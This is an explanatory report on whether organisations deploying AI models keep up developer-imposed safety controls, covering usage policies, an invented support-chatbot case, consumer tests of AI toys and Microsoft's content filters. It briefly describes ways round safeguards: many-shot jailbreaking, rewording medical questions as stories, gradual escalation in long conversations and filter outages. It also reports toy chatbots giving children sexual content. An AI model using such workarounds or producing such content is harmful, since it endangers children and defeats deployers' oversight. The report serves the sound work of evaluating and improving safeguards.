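# Do organisations that deploy AI maintain the safety controls developers impose on them?

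## What AI developers require of deployers, and what counts as maintenance

An AI developer is a company that trains a model and lets others build on it. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, train large AI models and sell access to them. A deployer is an organisation that uses a developer's model or AI product in its own work or in something it sells. Many deployers train no models themselves. They connect their own software to a developer's model through an API (a channel by which one program sends requests to another) and build a product around the answers, such as a tutoring app, a tool that sorts job applications, or a customer-support chatbot.

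As a condition of access, a developer may require a deployer to filter the model's output, have a person review it, block children from using the product or watch for misuse. Each of these is an imposed control, meaning a safety measure that a deployer must run because a developer, a buyer or a law requires it. Some deployers stop at formal compliance, which means meeting the requirement as written or as checked, whether or not the control works. Active maintenance can look the same from outside, but it means testing, repairing and updating the control as the product, the model and the threats change, without waiting for a check.

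European law uses the word "deployer" more narrowly. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, distinguishes four roles: companies that train general-purpose models, fine-tuners who train an existing model further, integrators who embed a model in a finished system, and deployers who use a system professionally under their own authority. In that scheme, a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool is a deployer, and the firm that built the tool on someone else's model is an integrator. Both use a developer's model, so both are deployers in the wider sense.

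Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* says that deployers can best address the risks of their particular product, rather than leaving every control to the model's developer, because they control the product's design, its users and the content that flows through it. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, add that a developer is unlikely to foresee every modification its customers will make. They also point out that a customer who modifies a model may lack the information about it needed to find the risks.

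### Four ways to impose a control

The usage policy is the most visible way developers set requirements. It is a public document that lists what customers may not do and what they must do in sensitive fields. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* sets special requirements for high-risk uses, in the version that Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI* (2026) dates to 12 November 2026. They apply when the model makes a recommendation about an individual in any of eleven areas, including medical advice, credit, insurance, housing and hiring. A qualified person with the authority to change the recommendation must "meaningfully review" it before anyone receives it as advice or acts on it. The reviewer needs the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field, and a licence where the law requires one. The individual must also be told that AI played a part. Among the exceptions,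 an insurer may pay a claim in full without human review where the law permits, but may not refuse one without it.

The same policy covers machinery. If a model's output moves equipment that could injure someone, a qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time, and something other than the model must enforce the limits on speed, force or dose. The stop control is comparatively easy to test, since somebody can press the button and see whether the equipment stops. The requirement to "meaningfully review" is much harder to test, and Anthropic does not define the phrase further.

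OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective from 20 November 2026, forbid customers from automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas "without human review". The areas resemble Anthropic's but add others, including critical infrastructure and product safety components. A separate clause requires a licensed professional to be appropriately involved when an AI tool gives tailored advice that needs a licence. Outside that clause, OpenAI does not specify who the reviewer should be or what authority they should have, so a clerk who clicks "approve" would arguably meet the requirement.

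OpenAI used to review applications individually. According to its policy's changelog, in October 2022 it let customers launch without waiting for approval, and in November 2022 it stopped requiring them to register their applications, relying instead on automated and manual monitoring for violations. The 2026 policy does require OpenAI's approval for national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses, and for intermediaries that give third parties direct access to its models. Anthropic also monitors, and may warn, throttle, suspend or cut off a customer. But a developer's monitoring covers the traffic to and from its model, and human review happens afterwards, on the deployer's premises, so the traffic may not show whether the reviewer read the output.

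A second instrument, the technical default, avoids this difficulty. It is a safeguard that the developer builds into the product and that runs unless someone changes it. Anthropic's products include real-time safeguards that block or limit certain outputs, and a customer in a field such as security research must apply to a verification programme to have them adjusted. The main advantage of a technical default is that the deployer has to do nothing. However, it can stop only what the developer can recognise as harmful without knowing the deployer's product, including details such as a shop's refund rules or the user's age.

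Contract conditions are the third kind of requirement. OpenAI's *Service terms* require anyone who builds a customised version of ChatGPT to ensure that it complies with the usage policies and, as between the builder and OpenAI, make the builder solely responsible for its configuration and output. OpenAI's *Business terms* have also incorporated those policies into the agreement with business customers, so breaching the policies breaches the contract. Contracts can also reward customers for using controls. Microsoft, for example, makes legal cover for customers conditional on certain safeguards. The law firm Marks & Clerk, in *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), warns that a company running a chatbot on Anthropic's model may be exposed to the behaviour of its own users, and suggests that it check whether its own terms of use deal with that.

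Finally, instructions for use tell a deployer how to operate the product safely in a given setting. OpenAI's *Under 18 API Guidance* requires organisations that serve minors to take reasonable steps to keep content safe and age-appropriate. Suggested steps include content filters, monitoring with a route for escalating dangerous conversations, and systems to establish a user's age. OpenAI reserves the right to audit these organisations and may suspend those that fail repeatedly or seriously. In 2025 it suspended a toymaker's access for policy violations. Instructions have more force when the law requires deployers to follow them, as the EU AI Act does with providers' instructions for high-risk systems.

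Developers also publish optional guidance, often on the same websites as their requirements. OpenAI announced measures against child sexual abuse material on 16 November 2026, including advice to companies building on its models (The Indian Express, *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT*, 2026). Kumari, in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*, describes the advice as recommendations prepared with input from child-protection bodies. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* suggests matching uploads against databases of known abuse images, giving users a way to report content and writing down who handles an emergency. OpenAI calls this advice a starting point and says it is not a "universal standard of care". Deployers must still follow the law and the usage policies, but they can choose which of the suggested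 tools to use.

One way to tell a requirement from advice is to check what happens to deployers who ignore it, because wording such as "should" is an unreliable guide. Anthropic's guidelines for organisations serving minors say that they "should" implement age verification, filtering and monitoring, and call these measures recommendations. But Anthropic also says it will audit these organisations periodically, and a customer with a high violation rate that refuses to adopt the measures when asked may lose its account. On its other child-safety page, Anthropic calls the same measures required. A deployer could in good faith read "should" as advice, do little, and not learn that the measures were binding until something had gone wrong.

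All of these documents establish what developers ask for. They contain no figures on how many deployers do it.

### Why a control decays

Even if a deployer installs everything on the list and it all works on the first day, there are good reasons to expect it to work less well a year later, even if nobody changes it.

Deployers' controls need maintenance partly because developers replace their models often. OpenAI advises companies serving minors to use its most current flagship models because they have the latest protections. But much of a deployer's own control lies in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the product sends to the model with each conversation. Staff adjust the wording until one version of the model behaves as they want. A new version may be safer in general and still respond differently to that wording, and deployers can find this out only by testing again.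 Deployers who fine-tune a model take on a further risk. Williams and colleagues cite experiments by Qi and colleagues (2023) in which fine-tuning weakened a model's safety training even when the people doing it did not intend this.

A change to the product can also leave a control inadequate. OpenAI's child-safety advice recommends a risk assessment before launch "and whenever high-risk features change", and mentions image editing, file storage and livestreaming as features that raise exposure. OpenAI also offers deployers a free-standing filter, the Moderation API, which sorts content into categories of harm, but the category for sexual content involving minors works only on text. If a deployer relies on this category and then lets customers upload pictures, the filter won't check the pictures for such content, even though the filter itself hasn't changed.

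Meanwhile, users learn new ways around a model's refusals. *Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Anil et al., 2024) described one method, which is to fill a very long prompt with made-up exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. Deployers could not have tested for this method before it was known. Most workarounds are just changes of wording that one user discovers and shares with others.

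Safety controls also need maintenance when staff leave. OpenAI advises deployers to define who reviews reports, how urgent cases are escalated and who may decide what to do. In a small firm, one person may handle all of this and also know why the filter is set as it is. When that person leaves, the firm may lose that knowledge, and its document will name someone who no longer works there until it is updated.

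A control that works as it always has can stop meeting a developer's requirements when those requirements change. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* of 2025 limited the high-risk requirements to outputs that reach consumers and excluded dealings between businesses. The 2026 policy applies them to anyone who uses the model for a high-risk recommendation. A firm that was correct in 2025 to conclude that the rules did not apply to it may now be in breach without having changed anything. OpenAI's changelog lists fourteen revisions between February 2021 and October 2026.

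The developers' advice to test regularly suggests that they take some of these mechanisms seriously. But none of these sources measures how fast controls actually decay once deployers are running them.

### Twelve months of one chatbot: an invented example

A hypothetical firm with fourteen employees sells blood-pressure monitors online and runs a support chatbot on a developer's model. The chatbot is meant for questions about batteries, cuffs and returns, but customers also ask it about their readings. Under Anthropic's policy, interpreting an individual's test results to advise on treatment is a high-risk use, so the firm has three controls. A filter looks for messages about readings or symptoms and holds the drafted replies. A part-time nurse corrects or approves each held reply. The system prompt tells the model to decline any such question that the filter misses.

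In January the staff write 60 test questions about readings. The filter holds 51 for the nurse and misses nine, of which the model declines seven and answers two. The firm considers this acceptable and launches.

| Month | What happens | What goes wrong | What would bring it to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | The developer retires the model version and the firm switches to its successor | The new model answers all nine questions that the filter misses, where the old one answered two | Running the January questions again |
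| June | The firm adds photo upload, so that customers can show cracked screens | Customers photograph their readings, and the filter reads only text | Writing new test questions that contain photos |
| August | A customer forum passes round a wording that asks for "a story about a doctor" | The filter does not recognise the story as a medical question | Reading a sample of real conversations |
| September | The nurse leaves and the dispatch manager takes over her queue | He approves every draft unread | Comparing approval records: she altered one draft in five, he alters none |

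In December, the firm fills in the yearly questionnaire. It truthfully answers that the chatbot runs a content filter, that a system prompt restricts medical advice, and that a person approves held replies before customers see them. These answers reveal none of the four failures.

A better questionnaire would include a question about the reviewer's qualifications, which would reveal the fourth if the firm answered candidly. It would still miss the other three, because nobody at the firm knows about them. A practical test does better. If an assessor repeated the January questions in December, the change of model would show up as nine answers instead of two. The test would still miss the photos and the doctor stories, because the January questions include neither.

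The timing of an assessment matters as much as its method. A visit in December is a scheduled assessment, meaning that the firm knows the date in advance. It could hire an agency nurse for the week, fix the system prompt the day before and pass, even though customers had received unreviewed advice about their blood pressure for nine months. An interim assessment, made between scheduled ones, shows whether controls stayed in place.

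### Where the gap lies

Sociologists call what happened to this firm decoupling, which is a gap between the policy an organisation adopts and what it does, or between what it does and the result intended. John Meyer and Brian Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because others regard those structures as proper, and that having them brings legitimacy and resources whether or not they help with the work. Where the structure and the daily work conflict, the organisation keeps both and lets them diverge. It trusts that people are doing their jobs and avoids looking too closely.

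The second half of that definition comes from Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell's *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), which distinguishes two kinds of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a rule but does not carry it out, as when the dispatch manager approves drafts unread. In means–ends decoupling, the organisation carries out the rule faithfully, but the rule does little for its purpose, as when the filter scans text while the readings arrive as photographs.

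Inspection can close a gap between policy and practice, because an inspector can compare the two. It does much less about means–ends decoupling, where the organisation follows the policy but the policy does not achieve its purpose. Bromley and Powell argued that growing pressure for audit and evaluation makes it harder to adopt a policy in name only, and that means–ends decoupling becomes more common as a result. If they are right, a developer that inspects deployers more strictly against a fixed list of controls might get them all carried out and still not get safer products.

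The theory fits AI deployers imperfectly in one respect. Meyer and Rowan's organisations decouple because the formal structure gets in the way of the work. The invented firm had no such reason in three of its four failures. In each of those, it installed a working control and then conditions around it changed. A control that has stopped working is therefore weak evidence that the deployer only ever meant it for show.

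The behaviour of individual employees is part of what would have kept the gap from opening. In *Perceptions of Safety at Work* (2000), Mark Griffin and Andrew Neal studied workers in Australian manufacturing and mining and distinguished two components of safe behaviour. Safety compliance means following the job's safety procedures, such as wearing protective equipment. Safety participation means going beyond those procedures to help make the workplace safer, such as by assisting colleagues with safety problems or working to improve the safety programme. Griffin and Neal measured both by asking workers about their own behaviour, and the workplaces they studied did not use chatbots.

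Their "safety compliance" means actually following a procedure, whereas formal compliance may exist only on paper. A nurse who reads every held reply shows safety compliance. Safety participation, or initiative, is useful effort beyond what is required, such as reporting a fault or improving a control. A support agent shows it by noticing a photographed reading in the chat records and telling somebody that the filter cannot read photographs. A deployer could write some of this into its procedures, for instance by requiring a new test for every new feature, but it cannot write a procedure for a workaround that users have not yet invented. If its staff do only what the procedures contain, it will maintain its controls only against failures somebody foresaw.

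### Signs of maintenance

Four kinds of records and test results are useful in judging whether a deployer maintains a control. Outsiders can observe these more easily than the deployer's intentions or diligence.

Dated tests come first because they are the easiest evidence to request. Their dates matter more than their number. In the invented firm, a test in the week after the March model change and another after the June photo feature would indicate maintenance, whereas a single test each December would suggest that the firm was scheduling tests around the questionnaire. The test questions should also change, since a deployer that runs the same sixty for three years is still checking against the first year's threats.

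Records of repaired faults are harder to fake. A convincing record gives the date somebody found the fault, the date it was repaired and a second test showing that the repair worked. An empty fault log may mean that the control works very well or that nobody examines it. Because many things can disturb an AI control in twelve months, there is some reason to suspect the latter.

Changes that nobody demanded can also be evidence of maintenance. System prompts and filter settings are files, so a deployer that keeps past versions can show when it changed them. If every change follows within days of a developer's notice or an auditor's letter, the deployer is responding to checks. Changes at other times suggest that someone is paying attention, but it also matters whether they tightened or loosened the controls, since a firm may loosen a filter unprompted because customers find it annoying.

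The strongest sign that a deployer maintains its controls is a good result on a check it did not expect. Such checks need not be expensive, because an assessor can often use the live AI product as an ordinary customer would. Human review is slightly harder to test, but an assessor with management's consent could slip a draft with an obvious error into the reviewer's queue and see whether it comes out corrected. Developers have already given themselves room for such checks. Anthropic undertakes to periodically audit organisations that serve minors, and OpenAI reserves the right to do so, but neither company states in its guidance whether the organisation will know the date in advance.

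## Toymakers using chatbots built for adults

Children's toys are among the few AI products that an outside group has tested two years running. The US PIRG Education Fund (PIRG), a consumer organisation, first tested toys with chatbots in 2025, for the fortieth edition of *Trouble in Toyland*, its yearly report on dangerous toys. A teddy bear called Kumma did badly in 2025 and much better in 2026. A plastic rabbit made by another company, Alilo, did badly both times. OpenAI suspended the bear's maker, FoloToy, between the bear's two tests, which may have caused the improvement.

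An AI toy is usually a plush animal or small robot with a microphone, a speaker and an internet connection. It sends the child's words to a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and speaks the reply aloud. Older talking toys played scripted lines, so the maker could check every line before sale. The maker can't do this with a chatbot, because it composes a new answer each time. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025), in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, found that at least three of the four toys they bought seemed to rely partly on OpenAI's models, although OpenAI does not let children under 13 use ChatGPT. The toymaker is the deployer here, and its job is to make a product for adults suitable for a five-year-old.

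### Four toys in November 2025

PIRG bought four toys: Kumma (which sold for $99), Curio's stuffed rocket Grok, a wheeled robot called Miko 3, and a cheap robot that couldn't stay online long enough to be worth testing. Testers asked the other three where to find knives, guns, pills, matches and plastic bags. They also asked about sex, drugs and violence, first early in a conversation and then in conversations lasting from ten minutes to an hour. Testers said they had to leave, to see whether the toys would discourage them, and looked at recording and parental controls. The same question could get a different answer on another day, so PIRG offered its results as a sample and gave no failure rates.

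In short conversations, all three toys mostly avoided mature subjects. Grok changed the topic, Miko 3 suggested asking a grown-up, and Kumma tended to give a little information before moving on to something more cheerful. The toys differed more on household dangers. Kumma said where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, Miko 3 said where to find matches and plastic bags, and Grok said only where to find plastic bags.

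In longer conversations, Kumma, running its default model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, discussed sex in detail. After some talk about a children's cartoon, a tester mentioned a single sexual term. The bear explained it, listed several practices and asked which sounded like the most fun. In other conversations it brought up sexual themes the tester had not mentioned. Murray and colleagues conceded that a child was unlikely to ask such questions in the same way, and in the most graphic conversation the tester had pressed the subject persistently. Still, a child who happened to use one sexual term could have heard much more than an explanation of it.

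When PIRG asked OpenAI about toys, OpenAI pointed to its usage policies, which require deployers to keep minors safe. It added that it gives companies some tools to detect harmful content and monitors its services for violations. PIRG could not establish whether toymakers had to use those tools, or whether they did. Curio told parents in its app that its toys did not discuss adult themes or violence. FoloToy made no comparable claim on its website, so there was little stated policy to compare with the bear's behaviour.

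### Why long conversations weaken the safeguards

In an August 2025 statement that Murray and colleagues quote, OpenAI had acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows.

Part of the explanation is probably how chatbots produce replies. With each new message, the product typically sends the model the conversation so far, along with the toymaker's system prompt, which might tell it to speak as a friendly bear to a small child. In the first minute, those instructions are most of the text the model receives. Forty minutes later, they may be a few lines above thousands of words of conversation, some of it on subjects no small child would raise, and the model tends to continue in the way the conversation has been going. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote PIRG's reports, described something like this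 to the Californian television station KERO after the 2026 tests. According to the station's report, *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*, the two worst toys started out treating the user as a child and lost that context as the conversation went on.

Gradual questioning makes the problem worse. A filter that checks one message at a time may pass every step from dating to kissing to something explicit, because each step seems small.

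Miko 3 avoided the problem in 2025 because it remembered very little of a conversation. When a tester told it his favourite colour and then asked what it was, the robot could not answer, and outside a special chat mode it treated each question as if it were the first. PIRG thought this might make the toy less engaging, but it also gave conversations less chance to drift. A toymaker that wants a companion to remember a child's birthday has a commercial reason to give it a longer memory, and then needs safeguards that hold over longer conversations. The toy Grok showed that this is possible, since it refused to discuss weapons even during a game about Norse warriors.

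This matters for testing toys as well as building them. Asking forbidden questions one at a time would have shown that all three toys dodged most of those about sex and drugs, so Kumma's maker could have run such a test, recorded the result honestly and still put the toy on sale.

### Suspension, audit and return

OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies a day after PIRG published, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, a news report from that December. OpenAI did not disclose the terms. *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice on BDSM* reports that FoloToy's chief executive, Larry Wang, told CNN the company had withdrawn Kumma and its other AI toys and was conducting an internal safety audit. The timing suggests that PIRG's testers, rather than OpenAI's monitoring, prompted OpenAI to act, though it may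 already have had its own concerns about the bear.

By mid-December FoloToy was selling Kumma again, and PIRG had retested the bear. PIRG reported, between two of its annual reports, that Kumma no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual fetishes. This is useful evidence that something had been fixed, but the retest came only about four weeks after the scandal, when FoloToy had strong reason to be careful. Outsiders also cannot learn what a company changed from an announcement that it is auditing itself.

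PIRG's December report, *Artificial Companions, Real Risks*, added a new toy, the Alilo Smart AI Bunny. Its answers covered sexual fetishes in some detail, according to Landymore's *Another AI-Powered Children's Toy Just Got Caught Having Wildly Inappropriate Conversations*. Alilo told NBC News that it was conducting a "rigorous and detailed review and verification process". This seems similar to FoloToy's audit, but FoloToy had also taken its toys off the market.

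It is unclear whether OpenAI could have suspended Alilo. Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* reports that the rabbit's marketing mentioned OpenAI technology. *AI toys are telling kids how to find knives* quotes PIRG as saying only that at least four of the five toys in PIRG's December report "seem to rely in part" on OpenAI's models. OpenAI said in December that it was checking whether Alilo's traffic ran over its API, and no later account gives the result. Alilo might have been a direct customer, bought access through another company, or advertised a connection that it did not have. OpenAI could have closed Alilo's account only if Alilo was a direct customer.

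### Signing up as a toymaker

In March 2026 PIRG examined how AI developers vet companies that ask for access to their models. For its report *Not for Kids. Found in Toys*, testers went through the sign-up process at five developers. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked "no substantive vetting questions", according to Futurism, and requested little more than contact and payment details. Only Anthropic asked how the testers planned to use its models and whether their product was for minors. The testers then used three of the platforms to build chatbots that imitated an AI teddy bear, each in under fifteen minutes.

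PIRG put the finding more broadly in an email to supporters, reposted by markmgiese (2026), which complained that AI companies do "almost no vetting" of the developers who buy access. The two descriptions are compatible, because vetting customers means checking what they say about their plans and being prepared to turn some away, and Futurism reports only that Anthropic asked. Even unchecked answers have some use, though. Cross told Futurism that if she ran an AI company, she would at least want a list of everyone who had said they were making a product for children.

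The result for OpenAI is not surprising, since it stopped reviewing applications individually in 2022. Its monitoring can easily miss a toy, because a conversation about sexual fetishes may be acceptable in an app for adults, and OpenAI cannot tell from the words alone that the product is a toy. It would have to infer that from the customer's instructions to the model, if those mention children, or from the way the user talks.

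Google is stricter and forbids developers to use its models in products for minors. PIRG nevertheless found at least five AI toys online whose sellers claimed they ran on Google's Gemini models. It also found twenty that used OpenAI's technology, according to The Defender's *'Not for Kids'*. Sellers' claims are weak evidence of which model a toy uses, but if some of the Gemini claims are true, Google's ban is not keeping its models out of toys.

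OpenAI told PIRG that it has strict policies for all developers, acts against violators, and runs classifiers (systems that automatically categorise content) to help ensure that nobody uses its services to harm minors. Cross answered that companies that have not released their own child-safe chatbot should not let anyone with a credit card build one from the same technology.

The March report also cast doubt on the one widely known punishment, OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy. FoloToy was advertising access to GPT-5.1, a newer OpenAI model, while OpenAI told PIRG that the company's access was still revoked. The advertisement may have been false. Futurism suggests that FoloToy could have opened an account under another name, which PIRG's findings about the sign-up process indicate would not have been difficult, or that it might be running one of the models OpenAI publishes for anyone to download.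 A reseller could also have supplied the access. OpenAI declined to clarify further, and how much the suspension affected FoloToy depends on which explanation is correct.

### Seven toys in November 2026

PIRG tested seven toys for its next annual report, including Alilo's rabbit and the three toys it had managed to test in November 2025. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) and other news reports describe the results, which can be compared with earlier results for those four toys.

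| Toy | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kumma (FoloToy) | Explicit sexual content in long conversations in November; improved in December | Cut off inappropriate conversations, including long ones |
| Smart AI Bunny (Alilo) | Explicit sexual content | Explicit sexual content again, with safeguards weakening after about 20 minutes |
| Miko 3 (Miko) | Deflected most mature topics, but discouraged users from leaving | No longer clingy; parents can switch the chatbot off |
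| Grok (Curio) | Kept its boundaries on mature topics | Listened to nearby conversations whenever it was on |

Alilo markets the rabbit for children as young as three and charges $4.99 a month for the chatbot. In 2026 the toy's answers again included advice on sexual equipment, and suggestions for finding bleach, knives, batteries and plastic bags. PIRG concluded that "whatever fix Alilo put in place has proven insufficient". PIRG assumed that Alilo had made a fix, but the test results would look the same if the promised review had produced none.

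The other toy that gave explicit answers, the $120 GoLabs AI Panda plush, was new to the tests. Its safeguards lasted longer than the rabbit's; Cross told KERO that they took 30 to 40 minutes to weaken. But the panda also had a long-term memory and could resume a conversation a month later. Once its safeguards had weakened, switching it off and on again did not restore them. If an older brother had an unsuitable conversation with the panda, it could therefore affect what the panda later said to his younger sister. A toymaker that tested only new pandas would miss this problem.

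The "Minor Mode" on Ropet's robotic pet, Kamomo, is an almost exact example of a control that exists only on paper. Ropet claims the mode prevents the toy from taking new photographs, but when the testers switched it on, the toy still photographed a researcher. It is unclear whether the setting ever worked, so it might have stopped working or Ropet might never have built it properly.

Kumma also improved less than the contrast with Alilo suggests. All seven toys, including Kumma, gave some information about where to find potentially dangerous household objects, a PIRG associate said in CBS News' *Maryland group shares annual "Trouble in Toyland" list ahead of holiday shopping*. The answers varied in seriousness. The panda gave a ten-point list of places to look for knives, whereas telling a child that plastic bags are in a kitchen drawer reveals little. Still, the clearest evidence of repair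 in Kumma concerns the failures that had made it notorious, namely sexual content and, in the December retest, matches.

### Did the suspension repair Kumma?

Losing access to OpenAI's models may have led FoloToy to fix its bear and keep it fixed, while Alilo, which suffered no such penalty, carried on. The dates fit this explanation, but the two companies differed in several other ways, and at least three other things could have produced the same result.

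Publicity may also explain the improvement, since the suspension came one day after PIRG's report and the effects of the two cannot be separated. Alilo's second failure is evidence against publicity being the full explanation, because the press had named Alilo too. Miko is evidence that toys can improve without a suspension. Cross told KERO that Miko had made significant improvements since 2025, and none of the accounts of PIRG's tests mentions a developer suspending Miko. Its faults were easier to fix, though, since making a robot express less sadness at goodbyes is probably simpler than keeping a chatbot within its boundaries for an hour.

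FoloToy's halt in sales may have mattered more than OpenAI's suspension. The halt cost the company income and gave it time to work on the bear. It also seems to have been largely FoloToy's own decision. Kumma's owners could already choose among several models, including one from the French developer Mistral, so FoloToy could have changed the default model and kept selling the bear without OpenAI. Instead it withdrew its whole range of AI toys, which suggests it was unusually worried or unusually conscientious. Such a company might have fixed the bear even if OpenAI hadn't suspended it.

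A change of model is harder to rule out. Kumma ran on GPT-4o when it failed. If FoloToy later moved to GPT-5.1, as it advertised, or to another company's model, the bear may have improved because the new model was better at refusing, even if FoloToy did little to its own safeguards. Parents would be no worse off, but the improvement would be poor evidence of active maintenance, and the next change of model could undo it. The Mistral setting had its own weakness in 2025, when it gave especially detailed instructions for lighting a match. Separating the model's contribution from FoloToy's would require testing the bear's old and new safeguards with the same questions and the same model. FoloToy could do that, but PIRG cannot because it has only the finished toy.

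Luck seems a less likely explanation, because Kumma did better twice, in December 2025 and again about eleven months later, and the second time it held up in longer conversations. A single better result could be luck, since chatbots' answers vary and a product that drew attention for doing so badly will often do better when retested.

Something in the bear probably changed, and the change probably lasted, but the evidence does not show that OpenAI's suspension caused it. There is even less evidence about what FoloToy did between the tests. *Trouble in Toyland* appears every year before the Christmas shopping season, so toymakers know roughly when PIRG will test their toys. And because the model runs on remote servers, a toymaker can typically change how its toys answer after it has sold them. Kumma may have given safe answers all year, but we would also expect two good results eleven months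 apart from a company that was careful only in autumn.

Alilo's record is just as hard to interpret. The company may have announced a review to satisfy journalists and changed nothing, which would be decoupling, or it may equally have been incompetent. In CBS News' *Some AI toys may not be safe for kids*, Cross says that many developers lack the technical know-how to make an adult chatbot safe for children. Earlier in the year, she told a reporter that failing guardrails are fixable, in an article that SoylentNews (2026) reposted, and Kumma's recovery supports this claim. Some small toymakers may still be unable to fix theirs, however, and a company that has tried and failed needs different treatment from one that has not tried.

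After PIRG's two reports of 2025, Fairplay, an American children's advocacy group, published a letter in which a coalition of experts called on toymakers to be open about their product design, data practices and "safety testing regimes". Dated test records from FoloToy and Alilo would show whether either company had looked for faults before PIRG found them.

These toys are also weak evidence about deployers in general. PIRG tested seven products in 2026, when campaigners had counted more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's American site alone, and its testers were adults who tried to make the safeguards fail. PIRG also campaigns against AI companions for young children. Those are reasonable ways to look for dangers, but they don't show how often toymakers neglect safeguards. A second group's results were at least as bad. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute put more than 600 prompts to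 five popular AI toys, and all five failed its safety checks, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Pulls AI Toys After 'Chucky-Like' Accidents Expose Disturbing Dangers*. Small toymakers may also differ from hospitals or banks, which usually employ compliance staff.

### Retailers and legislatures step in

After the 2026 report, retailers took broader action than any AI developer had. Walmart and Macy's removed toys that PIRG had criticised. More than 150 child-safety groups and experts then wrote to Amazon and eBay on 23 November, asking them to suspend sales of chatbot toys until independent tests showed that the toys were safe. IBTimes UK reports that by early December Amazon was removing most AI chatbot toys for children from its American site and had begun to require brands to get approval before selling them. eBay replied that it continually evaluates its policies.

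Amazon removed products from eight brands, including both Alilo, which had failed twice, and Miko, which PIRG had just commended for improving. This is discouraging for a toymaker deciding whether to spend money on safeguards. If Amazon removes products regardless of the toymaker's record, the incentive to maintain safeguards must come from the approval process. Amazon has told PIRG that approved products must meet extra safety and privacy requirements and offer experiences appropriate for children. It would be sensible to include an hour-long conversation in the test, and to repeat the test after the toymaker changes its model.

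Two states have gone further. California has enacted a four-year moratorium on making and selling toys with companion chatbots for children under 16, according to Common Dreams, and CBS News reports that the pause on sales begins on 1 January. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, has signed a five-year ban on selling toys that contain AI chatbots, which takes effect 90 days after she signed it. As these reports describe them, both measures apply even if a toymaker can show that its safeguards work.

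## Content filters and approval prompts built into AI products

FoloToy and Alilo had to turn a chatbot for adults into a toy for children, and much of the safety work fell to them. Other deployers buy AI products with safety controls already running, and only have to decide whether to keep, tune or loosen them. Microsoft's content filters and the approval prompts in Anthropic's coding agent are examples. Microsoft publishes detailed rules for its filters, but those documents give no figures on what customers do with the filters. Anthropic has published a good deal of data on how people use its prompts, some of which suggests that the prompts have weaknesses.

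### How Microsoft's default filters work

Microsoft rents out AI models, including OpenAI's, through its cloud service Azure. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, classifiers check both the user's message and the model's answer for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. They rate the text in each category as safe, low, medium or high in severity.

By default, the filter for the GPT models blocks content rated medium or high severity, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering in Azure AI Studio*. The default filter for the image generator DALL-E also blocks low-severity content. When the filter blocks a user's message, the deployer's software receives an error. When it blocks an answer, the software usually receives a code giving the reason instead of the text. The deployer then decides what to show the user.

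Other classifiers check for jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to break its rules) and for "protected material", meaning known text such as song lyrics, or code copied from public sources.

Any customer may change the severity thresholds, so a company selling a writing tool to crime novelists could let medium-severity violence through. Turning a harm filter partly or fully off requires Microsoft's approval. Only "managed" customers, who have a Microsoft account team, may apply, and Microsoft says it is not currently possible to become one. The filters for protected material and for jailbreaks, which are users' attempts to get round the rules, are on by default, but as of early 2025 any customer could switch them off without approval, according to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry*.

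Deployers may have good reasons to change the settings. A reply on Microsoft's support forum acknowledges that the defaults can block legitimate text, especially text containing personal information, and suggests building a custom filter with different severity levels. A charity whose chatbot talks to people in distress might find that the default self-harm filter blocks the messages it most needs to answer. Leaving the filter unchanged would keep the control in place but fail the charity's users. If the charity raises the threshold, tests the result and adds a route to a human counsellor, it is maintaining the control, even though an outsider who saw only the setting would conclude that it had weakened a safeguard.

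Deployers also have to watch for outages, because Microsoft still sends the model's answer, unfiltered, when the filtering system is down or too slow. The response carries the usual success code, and the only sign of trouble is an error message in the filter's results. Microsoft advises deployers to check for that message. A deployer that doesn't will show its users unfiltered text for as long as the outage lasts, and will probably never find out. An assessor with access to the deployer's code could see in a few minutes whether it includes this check, which would be better evidence of maintenance than a statement that the filter is on.

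### Legal cover with conditions

Microsoft gives its customers a financial reason to keep some of these controls. Under its Customer Copyright Commitment, the company will defend commercial customers who are sued for copyright infringement over their use of its AI products or the output, and will pay any resulting judgment or settlement (Microsoft, 2024). To qualify, customers must have used the products' built-in guardrails and content filters.

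Microsoft requires customers who can configure a product's safety systems or system prompt to adopt a list of mitigations that it keeps on a separate web page. Since August 2026, one rule has covered all such products, and it applies even to customers who never change the default settings, according to *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), a guide to Microsoft's contracts by the licensing consultancy SAMexpert. The rule requires nothing extra of customers whose products have fixed safety systems, as many of Microsoft's Copilot assistants do.

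Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*, in a version whose newest requirement took effect in May 2024, lists these conditions:

| Product or use | What the customer must do |
|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI and other configurable services | Include a system prompt that directs the model to avoid infringing copyright |
| Azure OpenAI and other configurable services | Test the product for reproduction of other people's content, address any significant continuing reproduction, and keep a report |
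| Text generation on Azure OpenAI, such as writing assistants | Set the protected-text and jailbreak filters to block |
| Code generation on Azure OpenAI | Set the jailbreak filter to block; set the protected-code filter either to block or to label matches, and comply with any licence that a label cites |
| GitHub's coding products | Set the duplicate-detection filter to block, or comply with the licences it cites |

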